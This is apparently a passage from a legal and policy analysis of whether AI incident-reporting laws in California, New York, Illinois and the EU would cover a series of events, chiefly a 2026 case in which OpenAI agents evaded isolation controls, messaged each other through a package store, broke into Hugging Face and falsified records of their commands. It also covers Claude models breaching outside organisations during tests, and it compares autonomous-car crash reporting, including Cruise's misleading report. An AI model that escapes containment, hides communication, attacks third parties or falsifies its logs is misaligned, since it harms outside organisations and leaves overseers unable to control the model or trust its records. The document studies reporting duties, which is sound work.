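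The attack fits the category of harm from a catastrophic risk more closely in conduct than in scale. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two of the kinds of conduct the definition lists. Nobody seems to have estimated the damage, but stolen source code, five datasets and a large clean-up surely add up to far less than $1 billion. On the broader reading of this category, the attack need only have carried a risk of such damage and done some harm. An intruder with that much access might have tampered with files that many other companies download. But Hugging Face found no sign of this, and a regulator would struggle to show that a loss of $1 billion was foreseeable.

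### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The fourth kind, deceiving the developer, is harder to dismiss. It applies only if the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The main model was probably above the law's computing threshold, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading commercial models at the time.

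The agents' messages to each other are weaker evidence of deception. They got around a control, because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, but that isn't the same as deceiving someone. The agents seem to have used the package store because they could all reach it. Staff overlooked the messages, but that doesn't show that the agents were hiding them.

The falsified records are stronger evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers examined, agents had falsified the record of a command or its result. Agents also tried to rewrite past logs, but the reviewers saw no case where they changed the master copy. All the fakes the reviewers found were small and easy to spot, and looked more like tests of a method than a cover-up.

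OpenAI's best answer would be that the agents were trying to fool a scorer. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the review that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One of the worst cases was an agent that submitted malicious code with a misleading description. But SB 53 protects the developer's controls and monitoring, and it doesn't require the target to be a person. OpenAI ran the scorer and kept the transcripts. A scorer that only grades a test may not count as a control or as monitoring. The transcripts fit more easily under monitoring, because staff investigating an agent would rely on them whatever the agent's reason for altering them.

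The evaluation exclusion probably doesn't help OpenAI. ExploitGym was designed to measure whether an agent can exploit a given piece of software, not whether it would fake its own records. A developer could excuse almost any deception by running a hard enough test if OpenAI could argue that all kinds of deception are to be expected in a hacking test with the safeguards turned down. The unauthorised messages also began in training runs, where there was no evaluation to exclude.

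Whether the incident had to be reported depends mainly on the remaining test, materially increased catastrophic risk. The argument for reporting is that the faking was part of the same collective effort that led to an unsupervised attack on a real company. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", quarantined the main model's weights and delayed its frontier training runs, which suggests it thought the danger had grown. The argument against is that the statute ties the increased risk to the way the model deceived its developer, and the faked commands were about a grade. The attack went unnoticed for a week mostly because OpenAI's monitoring was poor, so the deception may have added little to the danger.

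Snow was clearly right about the three kinds of incident that require harm. On deception, facts that came out in late August make his answer doubtful. OpenAI could defend a decision not to report, but a cautious developer would have filed, since the form asks for only four items and an unnecessary report has very little downside.

Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident.

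### The other laws

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the attack best because it has a five-day reporting category for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could still contest its duty to report by citing the AI Act's exclusion for testing or its narrower definition of a serious incident. The August reports weaken the testing argument because they indicate that a released model did part of the damage. Reviewers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which Digital SME says was already on sale in Europe, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, but OpenAI says Sol agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

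A full report under the Code would also have told regulators more than OpenAI told the public. The Code asks for the inputs that led to a model's behaviour as part of the root-cause analysis. Forlini notes that OpenAI's technical report left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. (Article 73, the EU rule for high-risk systems, is irrelevant here, since no system has that status yet.)

New York's original RAISE Act, the June 2025 text that never took effect, would probably have required a report too. The agents did things no user had requested, and the controls meant to isolate them failed. The Act listed both kinds of event as reportable if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI came close to conceding that condition when it said that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed." It could still have argued that a break-in at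 one company is weak evidence about the risk of harm on the scale of $1 billion.

The amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share California's definition, so the outcome would have been the same under both. If a similar attack happened after they take effect in January 2027, OpenAI would have 72 hours instead of 15 days to settle the same argument about deception.

### When each clock would have started

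Each deadline depends on when OpenAI discovered, learned of or became aware of the incident, and there are three plausible dates. An internal team saw the forbidden internet access in late May, probably on or soon after 26 May. The security team opened its incident on 5 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. The table shows when a report would have been due from each date, assuming the law covered what OpenAI knew by then.

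| Law | Would it have covered the attack? | Time allowed | Due, from 26 May | Due, from 5 July | Due, from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if it applies to models under test | 5 days | 31 May | 10 July | 25 July |
| California's SB 53 | Only as deception | 15 days | 10 June | 20 July | 4 August |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Probably | 72 hours | 29 May | 8 July | 23 July |
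| RAISE Act as amended, and SB 315 | Only as deception | 72 hours | 29 May | 8 July | 23 July |

The starting date matters more than the number of days allowed. Counted from 20 July, every one of these deadlines falls after OpenAI's public statement of 21 July, so officials would have learned little about the attack that they couldn't read on the company's website. The Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification, which was within the Code's limit if counted from 20 July.

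If the deadline is counted from 5 July, a report under the Code would have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The case for counting from 5 July is fairly good, because agents had held administrator access to an internal service since June and OpenAI had revoked their credentials by 8 July. But it is debatable whether this was already a "serious" breach, and OpenAI says it didn't yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant. The AI Office could hardly have prevented the attack with one day's notice. Preparing the report might have helped more, because the report is supposed to cover the chain of events, and somebody tracing that chain might have found the team that had seen the message board in May.

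The May date is the most useful for a warning but the hardest to defend in law, because the team saw a failure of containment then, and the attack on Hugging Face was still more than six weeks away. It also isn't clear that a team's knowledge counts as the company's, since the laws refer to what the developer or signatory knows and don't seem to specify which employees have to know it. If only senior staff count, a company whose teams don't talk to each other gets more time to report.

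Under the three state laws in force or taking effect in January, the reporting deadline may run from a date even later than 20 July, because deception is the only kind of incident that could apply. The date OpenAI first learned of the falsified records isn't public. The reviewers arrived on 29 July and delivered a first report by 5 August. If OpenAI learned of the records only on 5 August, its report would have been due on 8 August under the 72-hour rules and on 20 August in California.

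### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by any state over the attacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about it. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

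Both of Bonta's claims rest on general law, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other for public nuisance. News reports of the suit don't mention any claim that OpenAI broke SB 53's duty to report. Bonta is asking for an order to make OpenAI change its practices and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of the two named defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum fine for a single failure to report. A court could count violations differently, and the order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

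The complaint, quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times" while testing them. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

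OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour since the attack. He did not dispute the figures in either statement, as quoted. No court has tested the state's claims.

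### What the 80 and the 27 count

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the larger figure counts cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The published extracts of the complaint don't explain what OpenAI treats as losing control, or how it separates one incident from the next. An agent that sent a single forbidden query and 700 agents that spent days inside another company's systems might each count as one incident. The figure also includes only what OpenAI noticed, and OpenAI didn't notice the Hugging Face attack for a week.

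OpenAI had made the 27 incidents public. Even if all of them are among the 80, the public had heard of only about a third. Some affected organisations may have known about others, because the redacted messages OpenAI gave the state include a few dozen sent to outsiders about particular security incidents. On 16 September the company had promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", so a gap this wide two months later needs explaining. One innocent explanation is that it was still reviewing older cases.

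Neither figure counts reports under SB 53 or breaches of it. A developer could lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report any of it to California, provided that nobody was hurt and no model deceived the developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. The state seems to have learned of most of these cases only because the attorney general was investigating. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 80 without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran, over what period and on which tasks. Tens of thousands of agents were launched in just the ExploitGym tests that began on 8 July.

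## Other events tested against the thresholds

This section uses seven simpler events, five real and two invented, to show which words in each law decide whether a company must report. The answers assume that every law applied on the date of the event. In fact, New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect, Article 73 does not yet cover any system, and two of the events happened before SB 53 applied. The three state laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, so the answer is the same under all three unless the text notes a difference.

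### Claude in three organisations' systems: nobody injured

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside computers. A third got into a company's web application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment they were using.

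Anthropic had nothing to report under the state laws. Nobody was hurt, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The deception category fits this case less well than it fits the Hugging Face attack. The models wrote down their doubts about whether the targets were real, where Anthropic could later read them. One model hid code in the package it published, but the people it misled were outside Anthropic, and the definition covers only deception of the developer.

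Even if the intrusion had disabled an ambulance service's database and a patient had died, the event would have counted only if Anthropic had lost control of its model. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It could argue that Claude did what the test asked in an environment that people had mistakenly connected to the internet. A regulator could reply that a company is not in control of a model that is attacking strangers without the company's knowledge. The regulator's reading seems better for a law about public safety, but SB 53 doesn't define loss of control.

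Under the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, the intrusions fit the category of serious cybersecurity breaches that must be reported within five days. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July 2026, so a report was due by 29 July, the day before it published its account. Officials said the company had briefed the Commission before going public, so it may have met the deadline. The earliest intrusions dated from April, but the five days began only once Anthropic had looked for the intrusions and found them.

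Anthropic could also invoke the AI Act's exclusion for testing. Its argument is strongest for the model that stopped, an unreleased internal research model. For the other two, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the argument depends largely on whether they were already on the European market when the tests ran.

### Gemini and Meta models: a contractor runs the test

Models from Google and Meta also broke into companies during tests that Irregular ran. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models. The fact that no one was injured is enough to explain why.

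Contractor testing also makes it harder to determine when the reporting period starts. A testing firm that trains no frontier models has no reporting duty under any of these laws. The developer must report wherever the model was running, but the deadline depends on what the developer knows. If a contractor's analyst notices an intrusion in April and mentions it to the developer in July, the developer can argue that its 15 days or 72 hours began in July. A state could respond that the contractor was the developer's agent, since American courts often attribute an agent's knowledge to the company it works for. A developer could avoid this dispute by requiring same-day notice in the contract, but none of the state laws requires it to.

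The two regular documents that *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires from large developers also tend not to cover tests of this kind. A developer must produce a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but the bill's definition of "deploy" leaves out giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. The confidential summaries cover risks from "internal use", and a test on a contractor's machines may not be internal. The incident form has the same problem. Its only question on this point is whether the incident was associated with internal use, so a developer could truthfully answer no, and the state would not learn that the model had never been released.

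The RAISE Act has a geographical limit, which SB 53 lacks according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so how the Act applies to work with contractors may depend on where they are. Lending an unreleased model to a New York testing firm would not count as deploying it there, since New York has the same exception for evaluation. But running the model on that firm's New York servers probably would count as operating it there.

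Google has signed the EU's Code of Practice and Meta has not, so their duties differ for the same kind of event. Google must report within five days, subject to the same dispute about testing. Meta can argue that it has nothing to report unless the break-in seriously harmed property or breached fundamental-rights law, for example because the agent opened Europeans' personal data.

### The Medicare portal: months between the event and the warning

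In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it in September.

Opening files injures nobody directly, so OpenAI owed no report under the state laws. Under the Code, the event could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, depending on what the files contained. OpenAI could also object that nothing happened in Europe. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the Code's incident rules, describes systemic risk as having a significant impact on the EU market, and asks signatories to interpret their commitments with systemic risk in mind. But the commitment on incidents sets no geographical limit, and an agent that can open an Australian health agency's files can presumably open a European agency's files too.

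As with the Hugging Face attack, the deadlines depend on when OpenAI found out. Assume for illustration that the agent opened the files on 15 June and the reporting thresholds were met:

| Time allowed | Report due if OpenAI knew on 15 June | Report due if OpenAI learned on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 18 June | 4 September |
| 5 days (EU Code) | 20 June | 6 September |
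| 15 days (California) | 30 June | 16 September |

A company that reviewed its agents' logs only every three months could therefore meet all these deadlines and still leave the victim uninformed for months. The Code partly addresses this problem. Its preamble warns that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before the company notices the incident, and signatories must keep the relevant records for at least five years. SB 53 doesn't seem to have a similar rule for agents' logs.

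Even a report filed on time might not have reached Australia. All these laws require the company to report to its regulator, but none clearly requires it to tell the organisation whose files its agent opened. California and Illinois may forward reports to certain bodies, which do not include foreign governments, while New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion.

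### The espionage campaign: misuse by a person

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people intervened at only a few important decisions in each attack. The hackers had got Claude to take part by presenting the attacks as legitimate security work.

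No state law would have required Anthropic to report the hackers' use of Claude. The hackers deceived Claude, which did not itself deceive Anthropic. Nobody seems to have been hurt, and Anthropic did not claim damage on the scale of $1 billion.

If the damage had been that large, the outcome would have depended on whether the hackers were meaningfully supervising Claude. Anthropic could argue that they were, because people chose the targets and approved the important steps, while a regulator could argue that a few approvals across thousands of actions are not meaningful supervision.

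The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or factor is responsible for the harm from an incident. Anthropic could use this clause to blame the hackers if somebody sued over the harm. The clause probably doesn't affect whether misuse must be reported, because the duty to report does not depend on fault.

Misuse is simpler to classify under the Code, because its cyberattack category applies no matter who was directing the model. The exclusion for testing does not apply, since Claude was on the market. Anthropic could still cite the AI Act's narrower definition of a serious incident, but this campaign fits the five-day category very clearly. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, so its report was due about two months before it published its account. It said it had notified affected organisations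 and coordinated with authorities, but that leaves open whether it also told the AI Office.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*: a death through the user's own act

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death. In November OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing among other things that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

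The state laws do not cover the case, even though somebody died. The category that requires only one death is loss of control, and a chatbot that answers its user, however badly, is doing what its developer built it to do. His parents might argue that a chatbot is out of control when it strays from its developer's safety rules, but on that reading almost any harmful answer would qualify.

The other possible category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in "a single incident". If sixty people died after sixty separate conversations, a developer could treat the deaths as sixty incidents, each far below the threshold. Deaths linked to GPT-4o, the model Raine used, might not count at all, because the model may fall below the laws' computing threshold. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o.

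Article 73 leaves out general chatbots. An app sold as a treatment for depression would probably be a medical device, so if the same conversations had taken place there, its maker would have had to consider a report under the device rules, even though the danger to the user could be the same.

Article 55 comes closest to requiring a report, because indirect causes count and, under the Code, a signatory needs only to suspect a causal link with reasonable likelihood. The chatbot's words contributed to the death through a user's decision, much as a triage system's ranking can contribute to a patient's death through a doctor's decision. OpenAI could answer that the doctor was using the system as its maker intended, while Raine was breaking the company's terms. But the Code has no exception for users who do that, and a chatbot maker can foresee that some distressed teenagers will.

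"Reasonable likelihood" therefore has to exclude cases with no real link. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some of them will die by suicide for unrelated reasons. If OpenAI had to report every such death, the AI Office would receive too many irrelevant reports. A case in which the chatbot discussed the plan with the user is different, and OpenAI could have checked the conversations against its own records as soon as it received the complaint. If the ten days ran from the day the parents sued, 26 August 2025, a report was due by 5 September.

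OpenAI would still have been the first to judge causation, while preparing to deny it in court. Its lawyers might well have worried about how a report would look to a jury. The lawsuit's outcome would not show whether a report had been due, because the court decides whether OpenAI is liable, and the Code requires only a reasonable suspicion.

### Stolen weights: a danger that has not yet hurt anyone

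In the first hypothetical event, an outsider copies the weights of a released model in March 2027. The developer notices the next day, and nobody has been hurt. A signatory to the Code would have to report the theft, but the state laws would require nothing until the theft led to an injury.

The state laws would still limit what the company could say and do about the theft. SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The company could stay silent, but it would probably break the law if it announced a week later that its weights had never left its servers, unless it said so in good faith.

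A large developer must also follow its own published framework, which has to describe how it secures the weights of its unreleased models. If the thief had taken an unreleased model because the company had ignored its own security rules, the Attorney General could seek a fine. But the company would still have no duty to report the theft, so the state would have to learn of it from another source, such as a whistleblower or a journalist.

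If a model copied its own weights to an outside server and no one was injured, SB 53 probably would not require a report based on property loss alone, though a regulator could argue that it does. The law counts intangible property when it measures damage, the weights of a leading model could be worth more than $1 billion, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model evading its developer's control. But the developer would still have its own copy, and the legislature wrote a separate category for exfiltration that explicitly requires injury. The argument also would not cover theft by a person, because the definition requires the model itself to act.

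A regulator could make a milder version of this argument under Article 55 against a company that has not signed the Code. The regulator would have to show that copying the weights seriously harmed the owner's property even though the original stayed in place.

### The recruitment system: a breach of rights without an injury

In the second invented event, a Dutch employment agency uses an AI system to choose which applicants to interview. Over six months, the system rejects all 900 applicants from one ethnic minority and invites a fifth of the other applicants to interview. If it had treated the groups alike, about 180 of the 900 would have been invited.

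None of the state laws requires a report, even if the system runs on a frontier model, because their definitions have no category for discrimination. Article 73 does require one, because recruitment is a high-risk use and EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in hiring. The system's provider must report to the Dutch authority within 15 days. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance includes a recruitment tool that discards candidates by ethnicity among its examples. Standard Intelligence reads the article more narrowly, requiring large-scale interference with rights, but 900 people would probably be enough to meet that test.

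The pattern is hard to detect. Each applicant receives an ordinary rejection and cannot see the other 899. EU data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, so the agency may have no figures that would reveal the pattern, and the provider may see only anonymous scores. If a journalist sends matched applications under different names and publishes the results, the provider's 15 days to report probably start when it reads the article, after half a year of rejections.

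If the provider built its product on a general-purpose model covered by Article 55, the model's maker may also have to report, because the harms in both the AI Act and the Code include breaches of fundamental-rights law. But the maker would need to know that its model had contributed to the discrimination, and it might never see the applications. The provider could also argue that its own instructions had caused the discrimination, which would clear the maker, but the provider would then have to admit this in its own report.

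### The results in one table

Each cell gives the answer and the words or condition that decide it. The column for Article 55 alone gives the result for a company that has not signed the Code of Practice, whether or not the company in the event signed it.

| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Article 55 alone | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | No: not high-risk | Arguably: exclusion for testing; "serious harm to property" | Arguably: "cyberattacks", but during testing | Arguably: "deceptive techniques" against the developer |
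| Claude models in three organisations | No: not high-risk | Arguably: exclusion for testing; harm to property or rights | Arguably: "cyberattacks", but during testing | No: no "death or bodily injury" |
| Gemini and Meta models | No: not high-risk | Arguably: exclusion for testing; harm to property or rights | Google arguably, for the same reasons as Anthropic; Meta no, because it has not signed | No: no "death or bodily injury" |
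| Medicare portal | No: not high-risk | No: none of the four harms | Arguably: whether the breach was "serious" | No: no "death or bodily injury" |
| Espionage campaign | No: not high-risk | Arguably: "serious harm to property" | Yes: "cyberattacks" | No: no injury, and damage far below $1 billion |
| Death of Adam Raine | No: a general chatbot is not high-risk | Arguably: "directly or indirectly" | Arguably: "suspect with reasonable likelihood" | No: no "loss of control", and not more than 50 casualties |
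| Stolen weights of a released model | No: not high-risk | Arguably: "serious harm to property" | Yes: "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" | No: no "death or bodily injury" |
| Biased recruitment system | Yes: breach of fundamental-rights law | Arguably: only if a covered model contributed | Arguably: only if a covered model contributed | No: no category for discrimination |

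## What mandatory reports on automated cars and AI medical devices have shown

American regulators already collect mandatory reports on automated cars and AI medical devices. Researchers have used the car reports to calculate how often one company's driverless vehicles crash. The device reports have not produced a comparable failure rate, although the reporting requirement for devices is older and in one respect broader.

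### Which crashes companies must report

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in Waymo's driverless robotaxis. Level 2 driver assistance, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, controls steering and speed together, but a human driver must stay attentive throughout.

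NHTSA's order lists the companies that must report. In May 2026 the list had 106 makers, developers and operators, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Naming companies avoids the arguments over computing power and revenue in the AI laws, but NHTSA has to keep the list up to date.

A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The 30 seconds matter because a system may hand control back to the driver just before an impact. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), sets these deadlines:

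| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, where the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
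| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, which under the order can be a news article, a customer's phone call or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified the facts. California's "discovering" and New York's "reasonable belief" leave a developer more room to say that it did not yet know. Because the order defines notice so broadly, first reports can be incomplete or wrong. A company must send an update if it later receives important new information about a serious crash, but it does not have to look for any.

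The penalties are also far higher than the $1 million to $3 million per violation in the state AI laws. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What the amendments did to the count

NHTSA amended the order within weeks, and the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) took effect that August. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) followed in May 2023. Both still required companies to report very minor contact involving an automated vehicle, such as scraping the underside of a car while turning into a parking lot.

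Under the 2023 version, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day. Two companies connected with the same vehicle could both have to report the same crash, and a company with nothing to report had to file a statement saying so every month.

The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, removed all of this. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow-away. NHTSA estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319.

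NHTSA's reasons for dropping the one-day deadline are also relevant to the short deadlines in the AI laws. Companies had complained that they needed staff on call on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash, without waiting for the formal process. Duplicate reports were of little use to investigators and sometimes confused them when it was unclear that the reports described a known crash. Separate reports of one AI incident to three states may cause the same confusion.

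The amendment makes it hard to compare crash counts before and after June 2025. A crash in which a delivery van did $600 of damage to a stopped robotaxi would have counted in May 2025 but not in July. NHTSA does not seem to have published an estimate of how many reports the change removed.

The total is likely to rise despite the narrower rule. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found 977 separate incidents involving highly automated vehicles in the reports from July 2021 to December 2024, or about 280 a year. NHTSA now expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems. That forecast may prove too high, and it covers a slightly wider group of vehicles, but most of the difference must come from a large increase in automated driving. A reader who saw only the counts might wrongly conclude that the cars had become much more dangerous.

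NHTSA's crash-reporting order may be temporary, since the current version lasts three years from April 2025. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* described a plan in 2025 to make it a permanent rule, but in May 2026 NHTSA said it would keep the order unchanged for now.

### From crash reports to a crash rate

Turning a count of automated-car incidents into a rate requires knowing how many miles the cars drove. Waymo publishes its mileage and says its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025.

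The newest peer-reviewed comparison using such figures seems to be Waymo's own study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The study sorted crashes into eleven types and compared Waymo's rate with a human benchmark built from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. Waymo's rate of intersection crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower than the benchmark. Human Progress's summary of the paper also lists reductions of 92% for crashes involving pedestrians, 82% for those involving cyclists and 74% for side impacts. Waymo had an obvious interest in the result, and injuries to cyclists and pedestrians are rare enough that a few more or fewer would noticeably change those percentages.

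Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, provide an independent check in a July 2026 preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. They used the reports to NHTSA, but spent most of their work finding out which of these described a crash that a human driver would also have reported.

American drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 in damage, and about half of all crashes go unreported, whereas Waymo was reporting even scrapes. Damage costs are also a poor basis for comparison, because a light bump can destroy an expensive sensor on a driverless car. The researchers therefore read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had no special sensors or company name.

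| What the researchers counted, July 2021 to December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Records in NHTSA's files | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing updates and duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation in use | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would have reported, or might have | 159 |
| Of those, crashes involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Of those, crashes with no human driver in the Waymo vehicle | 64 |

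Fewer than one record in ten described a crash comparable with those in police files, so dividing the raw number of records by the miles driven would have produced a meaningless figure.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles during the period studied, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers on similar roads in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. If crashes happen independently, chance could plausibly have produced about 49 to 82 crashes at the same underlying risk, which corresponds to a reduction of roughly 60% to 76%.

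That range doesn't account for mistakes in judging which crashes to count. Two of the three authors had to agree on each crash, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion, but the judgement is still subjective. Only a very large error would change the conclusion, because Waymo would have needed about 203 comparable crashes to match the human rate.

The results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, it was 4% higher. Nearly four-fifths of the miles date from 2024, so the study mostly describes how the cars drove that year. It excludes freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. It also cannot compare deaths, because the reports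 contained no fatal crashes. The absence of deaths in 50 million miles doesn't show much, since American traffic causes only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

The check is also less independent than it looks, because both the crash reports and the mileage come from Waymo and the two studies cover many of the same miles. Waymo is legally required to report crashes and faces large penalties for failing to comply, but it publishes its mileage voluntarily. Nothing suggests that the mileage is wrong, and Waymo's crash rate would equal that of human drivers only if its cars had driven less than a third of the published distance. But for a company with a smaller advantage, a modest error in the mileage could determine whether its cars appear safer than human drivers.

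### Companies that publish no mileage

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Of the 159 comparable crashes, 50 involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, and 10 involved Zoox, another developer. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for either company without mileage data. Cruise's 50 crashes would amount to 10 per million miles, more than twice the human rate, if its cars had driven 5 million miles, but only one per million, slightly below Waymo's rate, if they had driven 50 million.

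The researchers judged that a person might have reported 35% of Cruise's reported crashes to the police, compared with less than 20% for the other companies. This difference doesn't show whether Cruise had worse crashes, had fewer trivial ones, or recorded fewer of the trivial ones, since any of these could explain it.

Driver assistance adds another difficulty because the manufacturer may not know that a crash has happened. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars send detailed data to their maker almost immediately, while other makers depend on owners to contact them. Suppose two makers each have 100 reportable crashes. If one receives data from every car and the other hears from 15 owners, the first will seem almost seven times as dangerous. A regulator that judged companies by these counts would give them a reason to monitor less. NHTSA warns against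 assuming that the reports represent all crashes.

Even the method that worked for Waymo may not last. It depends on the written account of each crash, which a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. The only other items a company can ask to keep confidential are the version of the automation and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The researchers dropped two incidents because the account was missing or too incomplete. They also say reading every account is unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS wants better national data on crashes and mileage.

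### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but technical difficulties kept the part that showed the dragging from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise sent NHTSA the full recording that day and then filed its one-day report. That report and the ten-day report of 11 October both omitted the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report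 on 3 November, a month after the crash.

Cruise had met its first deadline, and the crash appeared in NHTSA's data, so it would have been counted correctly. But the report omitted the car's behaviour after the impact, the detail most relevant to whether the system was defective. A regulator looking for defects therefore can't rely on accurate crash counts alone, because the reports behind them may be misleading.

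NHTSA could check the report only because it had the recording. A written report alone would have described an unlucky collision caused by another driver. California's form for AI incidents does not require logs or transcripts, so an official would have nothing to compare the developer's account with.

The case led to several penalties:

- The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).
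- Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million.
- In November 2024 it admitted to providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement.

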